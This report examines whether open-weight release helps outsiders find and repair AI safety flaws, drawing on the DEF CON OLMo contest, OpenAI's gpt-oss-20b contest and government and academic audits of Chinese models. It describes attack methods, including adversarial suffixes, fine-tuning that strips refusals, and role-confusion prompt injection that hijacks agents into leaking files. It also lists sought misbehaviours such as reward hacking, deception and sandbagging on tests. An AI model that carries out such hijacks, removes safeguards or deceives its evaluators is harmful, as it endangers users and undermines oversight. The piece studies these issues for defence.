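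A change that cut successful hijackings from 20% of attempts to 2% would be well worth having, even without certainty. Miller and colleagues describe two studies of small edits. In one, researchers in Singapore identified and edited a few layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered for safety, which made the models better at resisting jailbreaks without hurting their answers to harmless prompts. In the other, even minor edits to a single layer could lead a model to give unacceptable answers about subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Nobody could have told the helpful edit from the harmful ones by reading the changed weights.

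The person who has to install a fix may also not want it. Someone who runs a program wants a security patch because it protects them from attackers, and the same is true of a fix for agent hijacking. But the victims of a jailbreak are usually other people, so anyone who wants to use the jailbreak will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues added that safety updates often remove abilities that some users value, such as making nude art with an image generator.

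In open-source software, an outsider who has fixed a bug can send the maintainer a pull request, a proposed code change to read, test and merge. Nobel and colleagues argued that open-weight models have no equivalent, because confidently proposing an improvement requires predicting its effect on the model, which would take experiments with the training data. Outsiders also can't easily set up a rival version the way the OpenBSD team did with LibreSSL. They can fine-tune the published model, but they can't rebuild it on different data, and they have to redo their work whenever the developer publishes a better one. A company that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the developer to fix it, just as it would with a closed model.

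Outsiders can send a description of the flaw, prompts that trigger it, or examples of better answers, and the developer decides whether to train on any of them. Methods spread more easily. In 2022 university researchers modified GPT-2, an early open-weight model from OpenAI, so that it used less memory and ran faster on long texts. Miller and colleagues found at least seven other papers in their sample that used the technique. Developers had an obvious reason to adopt it because it made their models cheaper to run, and safety repairs don't usually bring that kind of benefit.

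### Tests that need the weights

Miller and colleagues collected 258 uses of open models, in papers published between 2019 and 2024, that required access to the weights. They compared these with research on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3, which consisted almost entirely of sending prompts. Researchers fine-tuned models in 67% of the open-model papers and examined their internals in 27%. The comparison shows that having the weights makes different kinds of experiment possible, some of which matter for finding safety flaws. But the figures don't measure scrutiny, because much of the fine-tuning aimed to make models better at some task, and the sample left out papers that only prompted open models.

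Anyone with a model's weights can look inside it while it works and calculate how a small change to the input would alter the probability of each possible reply. In 2023 researchers used such calculations to search automatically for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the open models Vicuna and Llama 2 comply. Seger and colleagues noted that the strings also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The researchers had therefore used open weights to find a weakness in closed models, and an attacker could have done the same.

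With the weights, researchers can also fine-tune a model in any way they like, and so check whether a safeguard survives a deliberate attempt to train it away. Some closed-model developers offer fine-tuning through an interface, but when Miller and colleagues examined OpenAI's version, it accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and didn't show what changed inside the model. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from December 2025, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper said that safeguards added late in training usually withstood a few dozen steps (small updates to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. Removing texts about biological hazards from the training data made a model about ten times more resistant than those safeguards had.

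Repeating a test exactly requires a copy of the model that doesn't change. One team that tested the mathematical ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's website couldn't find out which version it was using or control how random the answers were. But OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, and anyone who doubts a result from one of the 49 GPT-2 papers in Miller and colleagues' sample can still download the same file. They can check that it is the same by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents.

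With open weights, outsiders can test a model without the developer's filters and without asking permission. Users could remove the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, by deleting one line of code. That made misuse easy, but it also let people study the filter and the model separately. In 2022 researchers took the filter apart and found that it blocked sexual images but not violent ones. Studying the two separately also matters for political censorship, which can come from the weights or from a filter on the developer's server. Researchers who test closed models depend more on the company's goodwill. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) wrote in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the terms of service of many AI tools forbid or discourage this kind of work, and that some researchers had been told to redact parts of their findings.

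Closed developers could offer most of these tests if they wanted to. Seger and colleagues proposed interfaces that would give researchers deeper access, and restricted downloads for people the developer had vetted. Miller and colleagues thought developers had good commercial reasons to keep access narrow, since deeper access could reveal how their models work. Vetting also lets a company choose its own critics, and Seger and colleagues warned that a developer might pick an "easy" or "friendly" auditor.

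### Does the security community's experience carry over?

Hall and colleagues, computer scientists at New York University, argued that the case against security by obscurity largely applies to AI. Security by obscurity means relying on secrecy about how a system works to keep it safe. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole apparatus, and most of the field now accepts the principle. Hall and colleagues granted that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they objected that designers come to depend on the secrecy and that other people can't learn from hidden mistakes.

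They also drew on the history of how companies treated people who reported flaws. In earlier decades, researchers who did this often faced legal threats, but many companies now pay for such reports and expect the finder to tell them privately before publishing. On this account, AI developers are repeating the early, hostile stage. Their main example was anonymised data. Organisations published medical, census and film-viewing records with the names removed, and carried on despite warnings until researchers published attacks that identified people in the records, which changed later practice.

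One reply is that most of this experience concerns permission to test and report, which a company can grant without releasing any weights. Payments for bug reports, private disclosure and legal protection for researchers would all work for closed models. Kerckhoffs's principle also applies poorly to weights. A public cipher stays secure because its users keep a short secret key and can replace it if someone steals it, but a model whose refusals are in its public weights has no such key. The anonymisation example can also be used to argue against release, because nobody could unpublish the data once the attacks appeared. Hall and colleagues acknowledged that some people compare AI models with biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix.

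The difficulty of fixing flaws is also central to the case for caution. Seger and colleagues used a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe for judging whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. Its criteria include how many extra people would work on defences, whether good fixes exist and how hard those fixes are to distribute. For ordinary software, they thought publication usually favoured defenders, because patches are easy to write and automatic updates deliver them. For increasingly capable AI models, they tentatively expected attackers to gain more, and concluded that developers should not release some future models openly, at least at first.

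Anderson's symmetry between attackers and defenders depends on testers removing the flaws they find. If testers can find a model's flaws but not remove them, attackers keep the advantage of open weights, which let them find flaws λ times faster than closed weights do. If testers can partly repair the flaws, attackers keep part of that advantage. For a flaw that anyone can find through a chat window, λ is close to 1, so releasing the weights makes little difference to either side.

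Supporters of openness have good answers to parts of this. The contrast with software is weaker than it looks, because many server owners were slow to patch Heartbleed, and Seger and colleagues themselves noted that users of open-source software often skip updates. On misuse, Hall and colleagues pointed to encrypted messaging and the anonymous network Tor, which criminals use but which security researchers have overwhelmingly defended because they protect dissidents and journalists. Zingg and colleagues judged that openness currently favours attackers, but conceded that much of what is known about language models' vulnerabilities came from research on open-weight models and also proved useful for closed ones. Seger and colleagues also accepted that complex safety problems need many contributors, some of whom must be able to alter the weights.

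Nobel and colleagues took a middle position. They thought open models benefit from worldwide red-teaming, while companies with closed models rely on fewer testers and often keep the findings to themselves. They cautioned that outsiders can do only the kind of testing that doesn't require knowing how the developer made the model. That is true of the "delve" habit, but outsiders have sometimes got further. Research on models' internal activity suggests that harmful requests succeed more often in some languages because models are worse at recognising harmful requests that aren't in English, even though the mechanism that produces refusals is largely the same across languages. A developer who knows this has a much better idea of what to retrain than one who has only a list of successful jailbreaks.

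## Public contests to find flaws in open-weight models

Public contests are the closest thing to a deliberate test of the many-eyes argument for AI models. An organiser picks a model, invites anyone to look for flaws in it and pays for good finds. Two contests have done this with open-weight models, one at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2024 and one that OpenAI ran a year later on its model gpt-oss-20b. Participants found flaws within days at the first and within weeks at the second, but there is much less evidence that anyone repaired a model as a result.

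### The DEF CON contest on OLMo

The target at DEF CON was OLMo (Open Language Model), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data, training code and logs as well as its weights, and argues that safety research has to be done in the open. If outside scrutiny works for any language model, it should work for OLMo.

The AI Village, a volunteer group that runs events at the convention, called the contest Generative Red Team 2. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by the people who ran the judging, records 495 participants and 200 reports over two days. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants in the AI Village's first contest, in 2023, looked for single prompts that made any of several models misbehave, whereas this time they had to show that a model departed from its model card, the document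 in which a developer describes what the model should do and how well it does it.

The organisers wrote a new card for the contest and made its claims unrealistically ambitious. The card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, a separate filtering model, as a safeguard against harmful prompts and answers. Some claims included numbers, such as that the system would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A "vendor panel" from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation, played the part of a company receiving complaints. The basic rule, according to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, was that a report earned a bounty if it led the panel to change the documentation.

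AI Village's *Rubric* set three criteria for the panel's decision. A report did best if it described a clear violation of the card, if no published test already covered the behaviour, and if the finder had collected enough examples, in a sound enough way, to support the claim.

### Single failures and systematic flaws

Most participants came from computer security, where one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists. They submitted jailbreaks, typically one prompt and one harmful answer. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explained that the panel couldn't treat these as flaws, because anyone who keeps asking will eventually catch a model misbehaving. The card's 95% refusal rate allowed for one failure in twenty, so a single failure didn't contradict it.

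After half a day of judging, the panel changed the rules. It raised the full bounty tenfold to $500 for reports that showed a general pattern, and added a $50 payment for a single prompt that produced a violation. It then re-reviewed the earlier reports and paid more than twenty bounties, most of them for jailbreaks. It soon stopped paying $50 for such jailbreaks because people could produce them in bulk.

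One security engineer was frustrated when the panel first rejected his single prompts. He then earned some of the new $50 payments, but was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. He eventually demonstrated general failures of the filter, which earned him two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues thought he would have given up without the $50 payments.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher, won the prize for the best single report and wrote about the experience for CSET. He started with a jailbreak, then realised that the contest was about attacking the model card, which did not mention legal advice. He asked OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and the model summarised them. His first report contained eight such prompts, with statistics on how often each one worked. The panel asked for twenty, and he wrote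 twelve more. The panel then added a warning to the card that the model might give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional.

This was a real hazard, since lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. But the report revealed little new about OLMo, because other Ai2 documentation, which the participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. It did reveal a gap in the card that the organisers had written for the event.

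McGregor and colleagues did not say what share of the 200 reports the panel accepted, but the payments allow a rough estimate. They put the total at $7,400 from a $10,000 fund. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers’ Almanack*, the convention's own review, puts it at $7,850, paid to 48 people. If each of them had at least one report of their own accepted, at least about a quarter of the reports earned money. But after each winner has received $50, the remaining money covers at most a dozen $500 bounties, so the panel probably accepted no more than 6% of the reports as demonstrating a systematic flaw.

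### What limited the organisers

Judging took more effort than expected. McGregor and colleagues likened each report to a small scientific paper that needed its own peer review, and CSET reported that the judges spent the whole weekend reading every report by hand. They sometimes had to decide whether an answer was harmful when that depended on the user's intentions or on the laws and customs of the user's country. They needed lawyers for the legal reports and would have needed doctors for medical ones. They struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean, so after the first day they accepted reports only in English, which removed one of the main advantages of a large crowd, its range of languages.

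The organisers had also assembled the event in three months from four separate pieces of software. Most participants typed prompts into a web page, and the model replied slowly. They had no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, and no tools for automated searches or for attacks computed from the weights. Although the weights were public, people mostly tested OLMo as they would have tested a closed model. The contest therefore provides little evidence about what access to weights adds.

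Some of what they found came from the organisers' setup rather than from OLMo. While reading the reports, the panel noticed that the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and someone who had downloaded OLMo and connected the filter properly would have had a safer system.

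### What happened to the OLMo reports

The panel published the before and after versions of the model card, so anyone can see what the reports changed in it. McGregor and colleagues argued that the warning about legal advice would make invented case law much less likely among responsible users. The warning can only help people who read it, though, and OLMo itself was as likely to summarise imaginary laws after the contest as before.

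They also noted that repairing a card this way rules out each use only after someone has shown it to be unsafe. The developer could instead list the uses it has evidence are safe and treat every other use as unsupported. Outsiders would then not have to discover each hazard, but this approach conflicts with how developers advertise general-purpose models.

McGregor and colleagues reported that participants had found jailbreaks the safety team had not accounted for, and promised that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit. The contest led to a repair of the documentation, but web searches turn up no statement from Ai2 that it retrained either model on the participants' reports. Such a statement would most likely appear in the technical reports on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, though Ai2 could also have used the findings without crediting them.

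The organisers acknowledged the limits of the results. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, which announced the next contest, conceded that the findings of the first two had come in formats that developers could hardly use at scale. It said the 2024 participants had found new failures, which the 2023 contest had not. DEF CON Franklin wrote that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". Sven Cattell, who led the AI Village, argued there that nobody can properly red-team a model in public while the documentation of what it should do is fragmentary. His objection applies to any open-weight model with a sparse model card, however many people download it.

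### OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's contest started on 5 August 2025, the day it published the weights of gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. It was held on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and had a prize fund of $500,000. The target was the smaller model, which runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Participants could therefore easily work on their own copy, unlike the people at DEF CON.

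OpenAI gave a reason that closely resembles Raymond's, that finding subtle flaws "benefits from thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles". It added that each new issue could become a reusable test and each new attack could inspire a stronger defence. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, quoted both statements and listed the kinds of flaw OpenAI wanted:

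- exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring instead of doing the task
- deceiving users or pursuing hidden aims
- performing worse on purpose, or behaving differently, when the model recognises a test
- misusing tools or leaking data
- manipulation of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers

Weedon, who had run red-teaming at a games company, welcomed the contest but objected to its narrow scope. OpenAI wanted only previously unreported flaws, but did not make clear which ones it already knew about or had fixed. More familiar harms, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, were not a priority.

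More than 5,900 people joined the contest, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from the Munich research centre MCML. They submitted just over 600 entries, so most of them did not finish one, even with half a million dollars on offer.

### What won, and whether it was new

Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui won for finding a flaw in how the model tracks who is speaking. The model could treat text written by an outsider as its own reasoning and act on the conclusion in that text. Attackers could use this to make it comply with harmful requests and to hijack agents.

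They and an MIT researcher expanded the entry into a conference paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests, and OpenAI's own figures for standard jailbreaks were equally low. The new attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both gpt-oss models and on o4-mini, a closed model, and 17% to 52% of the time on three closed models in the GPT-5 family. In a second test, an AI agent had to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to send a secret file to a stranger. Ordinary hidden instructions succeeded in 0–2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. The new attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model.

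A contest on an open-weight model exposed a serious weakness in closed models. The attack did not use the weights, and someone with ordinary access to o4-mini, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, could have found it there. Nobody knows whether anyone would have, because OpenAI was not running a comparable contest on o4-mini.

The weights helped explain the flaw. Ye and Cui's entry included a program that read the model's internal numbers to estimate whom the model took to be speaking. In the later paper, Ye and colleagues applied this method to four open-weight models. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the success rate was 2% where the model was least inclined to mistake the hidden command for the user's and 70% where it was most inclined to. They could predict an attack's chance of success before the model had written anything. A developer trying to fix the flaw learns far more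 from that than from a list of prompts that worked.

Ye and colleagues called the attack novel, though they placed it in a family of attacks on models' reasoning that other researchers had also described in 2025. One of those researchers, Shuo Chen of MCML, led a team that finished in the top 20 of the same contest with an entry on weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning. At least two teams therefore targeted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had listed as an area of interest.

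Another winning team, from the company Holistic AI and University College London, focused on agents. Holistic AI (2025) announced that one type of attack succeeded 67% of the time when the model worked as an agent that handed tasks to a second agent, and never when the team tested the model alone. The exact figure deserves some caution because it comes from a press release by a company that sells AI oversight software. But the general finding is plausible, and it matters for the many-eyes argument because a developer who tests only the model by itself would miss such a flaw, while outsiders who build agents are likely to run into it.

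Holistic AI's announcement appeared on 23 September, seven weeks after the release, so the flaw it describes was found within seven weeks. By comparison, many of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities went unreported for years.

### From the contest to later models

The contest was good at making its findings public. Entrants posted detailed write-ups on Kaggle, Ye and colleagues released their code, and fifteen teams presented their work at a closing symposium. The symposium opened with talks by D. Sculley, an OpenAI researcher who hosted it, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a blog post by ndurner, one of the presenters. OpenAI's safety staff certainly knew about the winning flaws, and people at a competitor had the chance to learn of them too.

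It is less clear how the findings were used. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues said that the leading closed models can now mostly resist the attack. They suspected that developers had done this by training models to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning, rather than to get better at telling who wrote what. If so, the fix is fragile, because an attacker can look for a version that doesn't arouse suspicion. A model that distrusts its own reasoning may also stop acting on it, and people who monitor the model by reading that reasoning would then learn less.

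OpenAI's later models may have improved because it trained them against the winning entry, or for other reasons. General web searches turn up no OpenAI report on what it learned from the contest. At the launch, Weedon had asked for a report saying which findings OpenAI had acted on and why. The most likely place to find any specific change is in the system cards, the safety documents OpenAI publishes with its models.

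People who downloaded gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 still have the flaw unless they have retrained the model, added a filter or switched to another model. Any changes OpenAI has since made to its closed models do not fix the downloaded copies.

### What paid searches can show

Both contests show that people find flaws quickly when paid to look, including flaws that the developer's own tests had missed. They don't show how many flaws there are. Six hundred entries amount to fewer than six hundred flaws, because some describe the same problem and others are mistaken. Organisers could estimate the total the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by taking two samples and counting how many appear in both. If two groups of testers each find 20 distinct flaws and 10 of them are the same, the model has roughly 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 such flaws. If only one is the same, it has about 400. The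 method tends to underestimate the total because it assumes that the groups work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Even so, published counts of duplicates would be a better guide to how many flaws remain than the number of entries.

Contests are weaker evidence of whether anyone would look for flaws without being paid. The OpenAI prize fund came to about $830 per entry, which is little for weeks of skilled work, and ndurner remarked on how many people entered despite slim odds. Reputation and curiosity must have motivated some of them. Ye and Cui also kept studying their flaw long after winning. But OpenAI had chosen the model, publicised the search and promised expert judges, and most open-weight models get none of that. The DEF CON panel believed its best contributor stayed for the $50 payments, which suggests that even small rewards matter.

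A contest on a single open-weight model cannot show how a closed one would have fared under the same effort. Developers of closed models can pay for crowds too, and several co-sponsored a contest with a $171,800 prize pool that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. A fair test would have the same people attack open and closed models at the same time for the same prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest that compared many models. The models that failed more often had not attracted more attackers, so the differences probably reflected the models themselves. This shows which models are easier to hijack, but not whether publishing a model's weights helps people find its flaws sooner.

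Neither contest required the developer to fix anything or to say publicly what happened to each report. McGregor and colleagues wanted flaw reports to go into a public database like the one the US government keeps for software vulnerabilities. If such a database recorded which model versions had each flaw, anyone could check whether a later release had fixed it.

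## Independent safety audits after release

Most open-weight models never get a contest. Their outside testing comes from people who choose a model, run safety tests on it and publish the results without the developer asking. Since January 2025, government institutes, university groups and security companies have audited several leading Chinese models this way. They found serious weaknesses, sometimes within days, but some of the fullest results came out months later, after the developer had released a newer model.

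### DeepSeek-R1 in its first three months

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, researchers from the networking and security company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported trying 50 common jailbreak prompts on it. According to Fortune (2025), R1 failed to block any of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%. The test was small, but a larger one would probably have given a similar result. If R1 blocked even 6% of such prompts, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing on all 50.

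Other groups soon agreed. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found ten times as many unsafe responses from R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini. It also reported that OpenAI's service had rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini, so part of the gap may be due to a filter rather than to how OpenAI trained the model. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety and compliance tools, also published a critical report.

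In February a team at China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, tested R1 and its predecessor V3 in Chinese, using categories of harm based on the Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI (*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, 2025). In March the team examined the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found that distillation had harmed safety (*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, 2025). They then trained safer versions of the whole R1 series, measured no notable loss of reasoning ability, and published the weights. Outsiders had found a flaw, reported it and offered a repair within about two months of release, as the many-eyes argument predicts.

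*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025) showed that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on models from Google and Meta. It also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, which could mean that training the model to reason had weakened its safeguards.

### CAISI's report on DeepSeek

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its test results on 30 September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, the May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from the weights.

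R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, using the public framework AgentDojo, according to Tom's Hardware. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over the user's login details. This matters more to the many-eyes argument than the jailbreak result because users themselves want hijacking fixed. The absolute risk also depends on the American models' rate, which the ratio doesn't give. If that rate was 1%, the R1-0528 rate would be 12%, which a careful company might tolerate for some tasks, but a 5% rate would put it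 at 60%.

The comparison is more useful for choosing a product than for judging how well each company trained its model. A later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), explains CAISI's usual method. For safeguard and security tests, CAISI queried American closed models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters. If it did the same in 2025, the filters explain some of the gap between 94% and 8%. The gap also doesn't measure the difference between open and closed models, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, has open weights.

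MeriTalk reported that CAISI described its findings as preliminary. They were also slightly out of date when they were published, because DeepSeek had released V3.2 that week.

### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 without publishing a safety evaluation. Researchers from Constellation (an AI safety research centre), the Anthropic Fellows Program and eight universities produced their own, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. Clark (2026) summarised the results in the newsletter *Import AI 454* on 20 April. K2.5 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused significantly fewer requests connected with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. In an automated audit, it also scored substantially higher than the other two models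 on misaligned behaviour, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with people trying to misuse it.

An expert on the team then spent less than $500 and about ten hours fine-tuning K2.5, which cut its refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 100% to 5%. Such a drop is expected for an open-weight model. The original 100% is more interesting, because a developer who relied on HarmBench would have thought the model safe. It took a wider range of tests to show that its rivals were safer.

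Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, through its app and API on 16 July 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July. Outsiders therefore had up to eleven days to test the model while Moonshot could still change or withhold the weights.

On 23 July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. A separate test measured whether models could turn known browser vulnerabilities into working attacks. K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome,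 in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

Nearly all of this testing measured how dangerous K3 would be in an attacker's hands, and very little of it concerned flaws. The one finding about safety training was that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. The testers also lacked the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for other models. The British institute, AISI, said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it would test K3 on the same basis as earlier models once the weights were out. This is fairly good evidence that weights help auditors test more completely, though the two institutes also learned a lot in a week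 without them.

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), keeping to the schedule it had advertised with a countdown on Hugging Face. Four days were too few to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but enough to postpone the release. A quick repair to the safeguards would have achieved little because, according to AISI, anyone who has the weights can easily reverse refusal training. Withholding the weights was the only response that could have kept K3 from helping attackers.

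TechInformed reported that K3's licence places commercial conditions on some companies that offer the model to others, but none on internal use. The model takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight, so an individual auditor needs to rent access to it. Agarwal (2026) objected that the government assessment covered K3's capabilities but not its tendencies, then published a broader one-person study, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, on 10 August. It compared Moonshot's own service, with its filter and reasoning on, with the published weights on another company's servers, with no filter or reasoning. Since both the filter and the reasoning changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

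### How long the results took

The table shows the number of days from a model's first public availability to the publication of results. For K3, the count starts at its launch on 16 July, eleven days before the weights were released. The figure for K2.5 is an upper limit, because it uses the date of Clark's newsletter and the study may have come out earlier. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is dated 8 July but includes a share value from 17 July, so the table uses the later date. The date of the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a footnote in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office.

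| Model | Available | Auditor | Results published | Lag in days | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | Cisco, University of Pennsylvania | 31 Jan 2025 | 11 | Jailbreaks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | CAISI | 30 Sep 2025 | 253 | Jailbreaks, hijacking, capability |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | CAISI | 30 Sep 2025 | 125 | Jailbreaks, hijacking, capability |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | CAISI | 30 Sep 2025 | 40 | Jailbreaks, hijacking, capability |
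| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | CAISI | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | Capability, censorship |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | Academic team | by 20 Apr 2026 | at most 83 | Broad safety tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | CAISI | 1 May 2026 | at most 30 | Capability |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | CAISI | 17 Jul 2026 or later | at least 31 | Capability, safeguards, hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 | Cyber capability |
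| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | Agarwal | 10 Aug 2026 | 25 | Broad safety tests |

Governments got much faster at auditing released models between 2025 and 2026, but the fastest reports were also the narrowest. The broad study of K2.5 may have taken nearly twelve weeks, which is about how long a Kimi model stays current. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can identify who wrote a passage, lists release dates for the series. Moonshot released K2.5 after K2 Thinking by 82 days, K2.6 83 days later, and K3 87 days after that. K2.6 came out on the same day as Clark's newsletter about K2.5. A late audit of an open-weight model is still useful to people who keep running the old version, but it has lost most of its value for people choosing a new one.

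Publication can also come long after discovery. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026), a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled seeing CAISI test R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders were indecisive. If the September report was the first to use that work, about 246 of the 253 days between R1's release and the report came after the testing.

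The former official's account does not suggest that CAISI was giving DeepSeek time for a repair, and Cisco had already published R1's weakness to jailbreaks by the end of January. The delay may have done more harm on hijacking, which Cisco's 50 prompts did not cover. If CAISI's early tests did cover it, companies that built agents on R1 that spring went without a warning the government could have given them.

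AISI also withheld results. It tested the cyber abilities of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but published no analysis of such models until the summer of 2026. There is a reasonable case for withholding these results, because ranking free models by their ability to break into networks also helps attackers choose one.

### Who audits and what they have at stake

CAISI works for a government that is competing with the companies it tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and when CAISI published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Weak results for Chinese models suited the department, so readers have reason to check CAISI's comparisons closely. But CAISI later credited GLM-5.2 with resisting every publicly available hijacking attack it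 tried, which suggests the agency was not looking only for bad results.

Politics can also slow CAISI down. Senator Ted Budd's office cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined it in. The former State Department official, who wants Washington to restrict Chinese models, called CAISI underfunded and thought $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

AISI has no large national AI industry to promote, but the same official said its published tests covered only American systems until 2026, and called K3 the first Chinese model to get a standalone AISI assessment. The omission probably had more to do with access and with where the strongest models were than with favouring China, but it left users of Chinese models with less information.

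CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts touched on subjects sensitive in China. Like Cisco and Enkrypt AI, it sells security products, so it profits when models look unsafe. That incentive encourages these companies to publish quickly and test famous models, which may be why Cisco has the shortest lag in the table before 2026. They have little reason to retest a model that has improved. China Unicom's critical findings call for the same caution, because it followed them with a safer product of its own.

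University researchers mostly want publishable results, and they can get them by studying a model that nobody else has examined. But the team that studied K2.5 also included people from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot's, and Clark is one of Anthropic's founders. In his summary, he still took the study mainly as proof that Moonshot had made a very good model, and judged the model's safety problems less severe than those of DeepSeek V3.2.

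Companies that rent models to others might have the strongest reason to test them, since their customers bear the consequences, but they have published very little. According to the former official, Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it tested the Chinese model R1 before hosting it. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the testing to customers.

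### The models that auditors passed over

Five groups published safety findings on R1 within about three months. Most open-weight models have had no such attention, though nobody seems to count those without any audit. CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026. None focused mainly on K2.5, K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 or any model in Alibaba's popular Qwen series. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its first public analysis because they were candidates to be the strongest open-weight models at hacking when they came out.

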